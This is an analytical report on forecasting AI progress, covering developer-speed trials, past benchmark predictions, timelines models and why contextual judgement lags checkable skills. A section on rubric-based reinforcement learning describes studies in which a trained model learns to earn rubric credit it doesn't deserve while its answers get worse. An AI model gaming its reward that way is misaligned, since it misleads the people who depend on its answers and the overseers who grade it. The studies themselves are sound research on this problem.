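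The models of early 2025 slowed these developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) contrasts that result with newer models, which METR's later data suggest speed developers up materially. The slowdown therefore applies to older models, but it fits METR's finding that an agent works like a competent newcomer to a project. Someone who knows the code well may take longer to explain a task to a newcomer and correct the result than to do the task alone.

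Selection also affected METR's follow-up study. Some developers declined to take part, and others withheld particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in the raw data.

Random assignment can't correct for developers withholding tasks, because they do so before the tasks are assigned. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25 percent. If the developer withholds four of the tasks on which AI helps, only one of the remaining six benefits, and the measured saving falls to about 8 percent. That figure is correct for the tasks in the trial but far too low for all ten.

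Selection therefore makes trials understate the benefit of AI, because developers leave out the tasks that AI does well. It may also make company records overstate AI's success rate, because researchers keep the tasks that AI does badly for themselves. Both distortions grow as people get better at predicting which tasks suit AI. A trial could then find that a model has a small benefit while company records from the same month show a high success rate for the same model.

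Working time has also become harder to interpret, because many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer needs an hour for each of four tasks without AI. With four agents running at once, each task takes 90 minutes. Timed separately, every task takes 50 percent longer with AI, even though all four are finished in 90 minutes instead of four hours. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers average a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI.

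METR is now exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' records, which doesn't require anyone to work without AI. But this is similar to OpenAI's method, so it would also have difficulty with tasks that people never delegate and outcomes that classifiers can't detect.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would reveal little about an AI's judgement, because the developer decides what to ask for, notices when the agent has misunderstood and rejects bad work. Better AI coding could therefore double the developer's speed without any improvement in the AI's judgement. To test judgement, a trial would have to randomise who makes the decision, for example by drawing lots for whether the agent or the researcher picks the next experiment. Each experiment would use scarce computing time, and it might take months to tell whether it was a good choice.

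### How much judgement the records contain

OpenAI's records partly show which decisions researchers hand over to agents. For its September post, the company sorted the agents' text with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents produced more text in every category in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. Counting text somewhat understates planning, because a decision that redirects a month of work may take only a few lines, while a routine program takes thousands. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

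Agents have done better when contextual judgement requires facts that aren't in the instructions. OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at finding faults in the company's internal research systems, which outsiders wouldn't know. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took them over. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers asked colleagues for help less often, presumably because the agents' answers were good enough. But repairing a broken experiment has a clear goal, and the result can be checked quickly, so an agent that can search the company's files has most of what it needs.

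Choosing good research directions lacks both. Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning carelessly produced AI work. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. People can value agents that highly and still distrust their judgement, as long as they supply the judgement themselves.

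The interviews contain one sign of change between successive models. Researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. These are recollections by employees of the company that sells Codex, and "helped generate" could mean anything from proposing an idea to running the experiment that suggested it. Still, they are evidence against a plateau in research ideas, and one researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage would last.

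## How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been extending AI benchmark curves since at least 2021, and many of their predictions can now be checked, as can several predictions that progress was about to stall. Both can be compared with a no-change forecast, which assumes that every score stays where it was on the day of the prediction. On benchmarks, forecasters who extended the curves have easily beaten no-change forecasts. There are far fewer predictions to score on tasks that need judgement, and their results are mixed.

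### Early misses

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict AI's best scores on four benchmarks the following June. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, found that they had underestimated progress on three of the four. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was 6.9 percent when the contest began. The forecasters predicted 12.7 percent, and the outcome was 50.3. On MMLU, the collection of academic and professional exams, they predicted 57.1 percent and the outcome was about 68. They had considered both results very unlikely. Progress was somewhat slower than they expected on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a system can recognise images that someone has altered to fool it.

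The size of the MATH error depended heavily on the deadline. The 50.3 percent result came out that day and replaced a record of about 7 percent. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked too optimistic. But forecasters looking further ahead were also too cautious. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record that Steinhardt paid separately, gave only about a 25 percent chance that the score would be above 50 percent in 2026.

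Steinhardt then made his own predictions for June 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*). He partly worked by listing likely improvements and estimating how many points each would add. He could easily imagine a 14-point gain on MATH, and the score rose by 18. He had forgotten that larger models would also have more training text, and more of the listed improvements happened than he had expected.

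The best general forecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than AI specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI and other subjects. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025.

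Across the 38 resolved questions, individual participants did no better than either a no-change forecast or a simple extension of the existing trend. Both methods benefited from questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, but a no-change forecast would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest asked readers to predict the state of AI a year later, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. The respondents weren't typical of the public or of economists, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The last two columns of the table show how far off their median forecast and a no-change forecast were.

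| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes, percent) | 55 | 88 | 80.9 | 7.1 | 25.9 |
| Cybench (security competitions, percent) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use, percent) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 48.1 |
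| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics, percent) | 2.0 | 40 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 38.7 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($ billion) | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 25.7 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem (percent) | 0.45 | 2 | 0.625 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 40. People who answered late had an easier task, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and its scores raised the record to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench and 24 percent on FrontierMath. But even a no-change forecast that started from o3's scores would have been off by 30 points.

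The largest benchmark error, on Cybench, had little to do with AI's abilities. Many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because such scores would invite scrutiny. Others, noting that the test was hard, didn't extend the existing trend. On SWE-bench, forecasters predicted too high a score. They knew that companies were training hard for it and that scores tend to climb quickly in the middle of their range. Epoch AI isn't sure why the score stopped short of 90 percent.

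The forecasts on the other questions were less accurate. Forecasters gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in each of three areas. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent every time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. Many forecasters hadn't expected models to give useful help with weapons to people with only basic training.

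The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure from August 2024, although the true figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. On public concern, the no-change forecast was clearly the most accurate.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, had said that models were becoming more impressive at the pace that people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only at the pace that people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, though revenue may be a counterexample. Revenue is at least a rough measure of usefulness, because customers pay for work that no program has graded. But it can also rise because a company finds more customers for what its models already do, so it is weak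 evidence about judgement.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. Cotra overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks and badly underestimated revenue. In January 2026, Cotra published end-of-year predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Two of them extended existing curves. The longest measured time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra's median prediction for December was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was then 154, and Cotra predicted 169.

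Both forecasts were too low. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which was uncertain but more than halfway to 24 hours, counted in doublings. By 5 March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December. No one has reliably measured a horizon that long. If horizons have doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, they should reach roughly 60 to 95 hours by the end of the year, depending on whether the projection starts from Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. That is well above Cotra's January range and a little below the March guess. The capabilities index reached 174 in early November, having gained 20 points, while Cotra had predicted a gain of 15 for the whole year.

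Cotra also doubts that a horizon of several weeks is meaningful. A team can split up a month-long project, though it couldn't usefully split an hour of debugging, so an agent that handles 80-hour tasks might be able to work through projects of any size in pieces. But dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months, and most of that work would be deciding what matters and what each person needs to know, which is contextual judgement.

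The January post also set two tasks in each of five areas. Cotra gave AI an 80 percent chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20 percent chance of managing the harder one. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra reviewed all ten as they stood on 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80 percent) | Status | Harder task (20 percent) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
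| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from a paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done, possible by December |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or a very good visual novel | Not done |
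| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |

If the probabilities were right, five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of December. By mid-August, three were done or probably done, and a fourth was arguably done. Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted overall, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on track.

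The dispute over the mathematics paper is about judgement. By then, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. But several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper alone. Explaining it requires choosing what a reader needs to know, which proof checkers don't assess.

Wedding planning has the features that benchmarks leave out. Couples rarely know exactly what they want, caterers and photographers have their own constraints, and nobody finds out whether the seating plan works until the day. Cotra attributed the lack of progress to agents' poor reliability and judgement, but the evidence is indirect. Cotra reasoned that the demand exists and that news of the first wedding planned entirely by AI would have spread. Couples may also be unwilling to let an agent pay deposits, so poor judgement may not be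 the only reason for the absence of such weddings.

### From time horizons to automated research

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. It drew on a model that extended METR's time horizons until an AI could outperform the best programmers at an AI company. With median settings, the model's date for this was January 2027 if each doubling came more easily than the last, or September 2028 if doublings came at a steady pace.

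The forecasters had no curve for what came next, so they estimated how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time according to how much they expected AI to speed up research. If people needed five years for a step and AI made research ten times as fast throughout, the step would take six months.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this with a single calculation that starts from effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency. The forecasters project longer time horizons as effective compute grows, and choose the horizon at which an AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone they call the automated coder. The calculation includes a feedback loop, because AI that can do part of the coding speeds up research, which raises effective compute further.

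After that, the pace depends on research taste, the project's term for skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. This skill is a large part of contextual judgement in a laboratory. In the model, better taste means that each experiment yields more progress. Even a company with perfect coders has limited computing power for experiments, so once coding is automatic, further gains depend on choosing better experiments. Research becomes fully automatic when an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher.

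The forecasters had no trend for research taste to extend, so they estimated its rate of improvement from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. This assumes that judgement improves about as fast as other skills. In a later update by the AI Futures Project, the three forecasters set the rate at 2.3, 2.69 and 3 on the model's scale, which shows how uncertain it is. Two of them drew on new tests of research taste, but those tests use verifiable tasks, so they may miss the poor choices that agents made in open-ended research.

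The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from correcting the model rather than from new data about AI. Among other things, the old version did not account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out, and a bug exaggerated how much partly automated research would help.

The answer also depends heavily on whether successive doublings get easier. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take:

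T(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months, each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before, and an automated coder is 15 doublings away. The wait is 32 months if d is 0.9, 60 months if d is 1 and 127 months if d is 1.1. The first three doublings would take 10.8, 12 or 13.2 months, and the noise in METR's measurements could easily hide that difference. The AI Futures Model applies the factor to effective compute instead of months, but the effect is similar. METR notes that changing this factor alone moves the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

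METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the factor, and that rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range. The model implicitly treats research taste and software engineering as one skill.

In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project adopted a forecast based on such a speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI makes coding at the leading companies 2 times as fast and that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months. He also estimates that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If AI now speeds up coding by only 4 percent, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, it would take 44 months. The two results differ by about two years, compared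 with 22 years for the factor in the horizon model. But a forecast of faster coding still can't be used to predict when AI will choose good experiments.

The *AI 2027* project finds that progress has run at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. That is a respectable result for a forecast that many readers considered wild, although the forecasters graded themselves. The political predictions were less accurate. *AI 2027* predicted that China's government would be consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how prominent AI would be as a public issue.

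### Predictions of a stall

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the leading companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The 2025 survey began within weeks of these reports, so its no-change column can be read as a forecast of a general stall. That forecast would have missed the FrontierMath score by 39 points and the OSWorld score by 48.

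The reports were about pretraining, and they were largely right about OpenAI, whose pretraining loss hardly fell until February 2026. But it was wrong to infer that capabilities would stop improving too, because reinforcement learning could still raise them.

Many people thought GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, confirmed the stall because it was large and expensive but not much better on benchmarks than smaller models. Less than two months later, OpenAI released o3, which did better despite its worse pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 was a poor basis for judging the whole field because it mainly reflected progress in pretraining, which is only one source of improvement.

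Many users expected a large improvement from GPT-5 in August 2025 and found a modest one, and commentators asked whether AI would get much better at all. Over the next fifteen months, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about 19 points a year, faster than before. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, a forecast of no further progress looked right for the rest of 2025, but then proved as wrong as it had on the benchmarks.

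In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that an age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though he didn't predict that progress would stop. He also pointed out that models did better on tests than their usefulness would suggest. Capabilities have improved faster since then, so anyone who took him to be predicting a slowdown was wrong about 2026. His emphasis on new methods has held up better, since Anthropic's Jared Kaplan also credits algorithms more than compute for recent progress.

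People who expected powerful AI soon also predicted slowdowns. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expected a slowdown for the same reason and predicted a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet, but either forecast could still come true in 2027. Meanwhile, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder has moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

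### Patel and Erdil

Patel spent much of 2025 arguing that missing abilities, especially learning on the job, would keep AI from being very useful for years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) said on 13 November that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

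Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2024 models could barely solve any problem in a high-school competition, and in 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions. Patel accepts that AI has so far been much better at proofs and counterexamples than at posing deep questions or inventing theories. He argues that this matters less in AI research, because an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, whereas mathematicians want to understand their subject. A system that tries thousands of well-defined ideas could therefore make rapid progress without much theoretical insight.

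This argument could hold even if judgement is improving more slowly than mathematics. Its premises are that AI research depends less on judgement than people think, and that the systems this research produces will acquire whatever abilities are still missing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. He also says it is totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. The shadow evaluations described earlier, in which agents dropped their most ambitious aims and misread negative results, are evidence against the first premise. But they covered only two papers, and a company could run thousands of attempts and keep the ones that worked.

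In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI can keep making large gains in research from a fixed stock of computing power and data, and thinks the evidence so far is too weak to justify much confidence that it can.

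Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued that extending a trend works for tasks AI can already do with minimal competence, but not for tasks it can't do at all. His examples include a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which mentions neither programming nor answering questions. For tasks beyond current AI, he prefers to reason from what the human brain needs to learn them. If he is right, a flat trend in AI's performance at wedding planning is little help in predicting when AI will manage it. Erdil isn't predicting a stall, and he has criticised forecasters who assume that AI will keep its present limits.

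Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that forecasters such as Erdil can expect the same benchmark scores as everyone else but think the scores mean less. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risks.

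### Errors on checkable and judgement-heavy questions

In January, Cotra set two tasks in mathematics and two in logistics and gave both pairs the same probabilities, which makes them the best direct comparison available. Both mathematics tasks were done by August, if one accepts the paper "in spirit", but neither logistics task clearly was. If that is still true at the end of December, the Brier scores will be 0.04 and 0.64 for mathematics and 0.64 and 0.04 for logistics, an average of 0.34 for each pair. Cotra would then have underestimated AI in mathematics and overestimated it in logistics by the same amount.

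A rate gap would produce that result, but the result depends on one ambiguous task in each pair. If an agent could already organise the birthday party given enough money and the right software, which Cotra considers possible, the logistics forecasts were nearly perfect. Cotra also chose the tasks by intuition, so the wedding may already have been further out of reach in January than the mathematics paper.

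The larger errors on revenue, risk ratings and public concern in the 2025 survey don't show how well forecasts work for tasks that need contextual judgement. Forecasters had less data on these questions than on benchmarks, and the outcomes depended on customers, companies and voters as well as on AI. The errors were also not all in the same direction. The revenue forecast was much too low, but it should have been too high if usefulness had lagged behind benchmark scores.

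Forecasters need to be able to score their predictions, so, like benchmark designers, they tend to choose tasks with clear conditions for success, which favour AI. Cotra raises this problem about the ten tasks for 2026, even though they are much less tidy than a benchmark. A prediction that AI will choose research grants as well as an experienced foundation officer by 2028 would be even harder to score, because somebody would first have to decide which officer's choices were good.

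## Explanations of the gap and what each predicts

The most common explanation of why AI is worse at judgement than at mathematics or programming is that good judgement is hard to recognise quickly, which makes it hard to train. For example, nobody can quickly tell a good grant decision from a bad one, so predictions about grant decisions are also hard to score. Other explanations are that models lack facts an employee would know, that they make too many errors to get through long jobs, and that people don't notice progress in work that is still too poor to use. All four could be true at once, but they predict different curves for AI progress.

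### Training on what a program can score

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, gave the training explanation its best-known form in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Verifier's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make training easier: everyone agrees which solutions are good, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

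A model gets more practice when its answers can be checked quickly, and it learns the right things when those checks are accurate. The foundation officer's choice between two research projects has almost none of the five properties. Each check would require funding a project, and even a well-chosen project can fail through bad luck.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to check. But Wei points out that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there is no comparable record for hard-to-check tasks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on self-play, in which models generate their own training tasks, and found it concentrated in domains with verifiable answers. Progress on judgement may be slower partly because researchers have worked on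 it so little.

Preparation can make a task more verifiable, as when a programmer spends a day writing tests that then check any solution in seconds. How much preparation can help depends on why checking is hard. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) distinguishes tasks that are slow to check from tasks that have no standard to check against. A drug candidate may take years to test, but researchers know what would count as success. Much of the value of a new scientific concept such as entropy, however, lay in later theories and technologies that depended on it, so no standard available at the time could have scored it. The paper's argument is conceptual and isn't based on experiments. If it is right, training could gradually make models better at choices with slow feedback, such as choosing a supplier, but might do little to improve how they choose research directions.

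### Rubrics and model judges

A reward can also come from a language model instead of a program. The model grades each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming the likely diagnosis, 3 for saying when to seek urgent help and 2 for listing side effects. An answer that meets only the first two criteria earns 0.8, and a false statement elsewhere in it doesn't lower the reward unless a criterion covers it.

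Rubrics make model judges harder to fool. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 percent without rubrics, no better than chance, and from 64 to 84 percent with them. But judging a fixed set of answers is easier than supplying the reward in training, because the model being trained tries many answers and learns to produce the ones the judge overrates.

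In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions and had a panel of three stronger models regrade its answers. With a weak judge, the model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

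The answers got worse even with the better judge. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when it judged quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to points for including something, probably because listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

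The experiment used small models, one training run per setting and no human judges of overall quality. But *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar divergence between rubric scores and an independent measure of quality. It proposes varying the rubric during training so that a model can't settle on a template that satisfies the rubric. Both results fit the training explanation, in which a rubric turns a judgement task into a checkable one and the model may then improve only at the checkable task.

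Developers can also try to learn the standard from examples. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to train a reward that recognises expert writing. Such a reward stops being useful when it can no longer distinguish human writing from the model's. By then the model may be writing like an expert, or it may only have learned the surface features of expert writing.

Checkers written by a model can improve a model's answers without any training. In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write small grading programs and tested them on pairs of answers in which one answer had a deliberate flaw. They then used the best program to choose between an agent's first draft and a revision. Across six open-ended benchmarks, the resulting answers beat the model's direct answers 59 percent of the time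 with a smaller model and 57 percent with a larger one, where 50 percent would mean no improvement.

A checker that chooses between two versions of an answer can help only when exactly one of them is adequate, so a good checker may add little. Suppose this is true in half of all cases, and the checker then picks the adequate version 75 percent of the time instead of the 50 percent expected by chance. The overall share of adequate answers rises by half of 25 points, or 12.5 points. If neither version is ever adequate, even a perfect checker adds nothing.

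### Transfer from mathematics

Training on checkable tasks could also improve judgement indirectly, if practice at mathematics teaches a model to reason carefully about other things. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. They tested each copy on mathematics (MATH500) and on two sets of open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard), scored by how often another model preferred the copy's answers to reference answers.

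| Training | MATH500 (percent) | AlpacaEval 2 (percent) | Arena-Hard (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics problems, checked by a program | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, checked against known answers | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a model of human preferences | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone produced 45 percent of open-ended training's gain on AlpacaEval and 71 percent of its gain on Arena-Hard. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers, did no better, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Skill did transfer, but the gains levelled off well below what a different reward achieved. Open-ended training, by contrast, improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics did.

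The starting model had only been pretrained, so much of the transfer may be a one-off gain from learning to give a complete answer. A model judge may also have similar biases to the preference model that supplied the reward, which would favour the copy trained on open-ended requests. When Yin and colleagues switched to another judge, all the scores fell, but that copy still led the one trained on mathematics by 21.9 to 8.9 percent on AlpacaEval. Answering a chat request well is only part of contextual judgement, because the request usually contains most of the information needed.

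If larger models behave the same way, the training explanation predicts that both kinds of task will improve together at first and then at different rates. The gap between those rates should have widened since developers began relying heavily on checkable rewards, and it should narrow on any task where someone finds a reward that is hard to exploit.

### Facts the model doesn't have

A model can also decide badly because it doesn't know what an employee knows. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still wrote their own emails when models could draft one in seconds and had time horizons of about an hour. He went through types of email he had received, such as job enquiries, follow-ups to earlier conversations and requests for feedback. Answering them depended on information the model didn't have and on his own preferences. He could easily give an AI access to his calendar,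 but to give it his face-to-face conversations he would have to record them, which raises privacy problems.

Ho's example is an argument based on one inbox rather than an experiment. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which is better evidence that inside knowledge matters. Models also did better on GDPval when the task supplied more context. Missing facts limit performance however capable the model is. If a fifth of someone's emails depend on an unrecorded conversation, a model can answer that fifth correctly only by luck.

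This explanation predicts a gap in the level of performance that closes when someone supplies the missing facts. In the comments on Ho's essay, Thomas Kwa of METR similarly expected benchmarks that track economic value to be harder by a constant factor, with performance on them improving at similar rates. Another reader expected slower improvement on these benchmarks, and Kwa had found that rates of improvement varied considerably between kinds of work.

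Agents may be able to find the missing facts themselves. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, 19 of them professional work in fields such as finance and law. The agents could submit work, receive feedback and try again. Averaged over all the tasks, their scores closely followed this curve:

S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the highest score the agent eventually reaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If t_mid is 3 hours and β is 1, the agent reaches half of S_max in 3 hours, 80 percent in 12 hours and 90 percent in 27 hours. Among leading models released since September 2025, learning speed roughly doubled every three months. If agents learn a workplace as they learned these tasks, they could make up for missing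 context quickly. But each EdgeBench task came with a judge that scored submissions during the run, and an employee choosing a supplier rarely gets even one graded practice attempt.

Giving models the relevant facts does not always close the gap either. METR's critique-scoring task provides all the necessary reading material, yet no public model matches experts who spent fifteen minutes on each argument. In the shadow evaluations of AI research, the agents misread negative results they had produced themselves.

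### Errors that add up

Many jobs that need judgement are also long, and a longer job gives an agent more chances to make an error it can't undo. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of completing the whole task is then:

P = 2^(−T/h)

T is the task's length and h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one eight-hour task has a 25 percent chance of completing two in a row.

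Solving the formula for T gives the horizon at any required success rate:

T = h × log₂(1/P)

The horizon is 0.32h for 80 percent success, since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, and 0.0145h for 99 percent, since log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would therefore be 80 percent reliable on tasks that take a little over three hours, but 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take less than nine minutes.

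These horizons are all fixed fractions of h, so they double at the same rate. The reliability explanation therefore predicts a gap in level, which is largest for work where mistakes do the most harm. A 99 percent horizon is about 1/69 as long as a 50 percent horizon, so it trails by 6.1 doublings. That lag is 22 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 43 months at its original estimate of seven months.

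Ord found that the formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer constant. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested it on mathematical programming puzzles and found that models came surprisingly close to it, even though these puzzles often depend on one insight rather than a long chain of steps. But Kwa and colleagues measured 80 percent horizons that were a sixth to a quarter of the 50 percent horizons, shorter than the third that the formula predicts.

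In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that raised T/h to a power k:

P = 2^(−(T/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original formula. When k is below 1, the error rate falls as the task goes on. The analysis put k below 1 for every model, typically near 0.6, and at about 0.37 for people. With the same 50 percent horizon, people would therefore do better than models on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Estimates of high reliability depend heavily on which curve one uses, as these figures for a 50 percent horizon of ten hours illustrate:

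| Curve | 80 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 3 hours 13 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| METR's curve, with a slope of 0.86 | 2 hours | 2.9 minutes |
| Falling error rate, with k = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-rate curve, but Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of the 99 percent horizon differ by a factor of about 20. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

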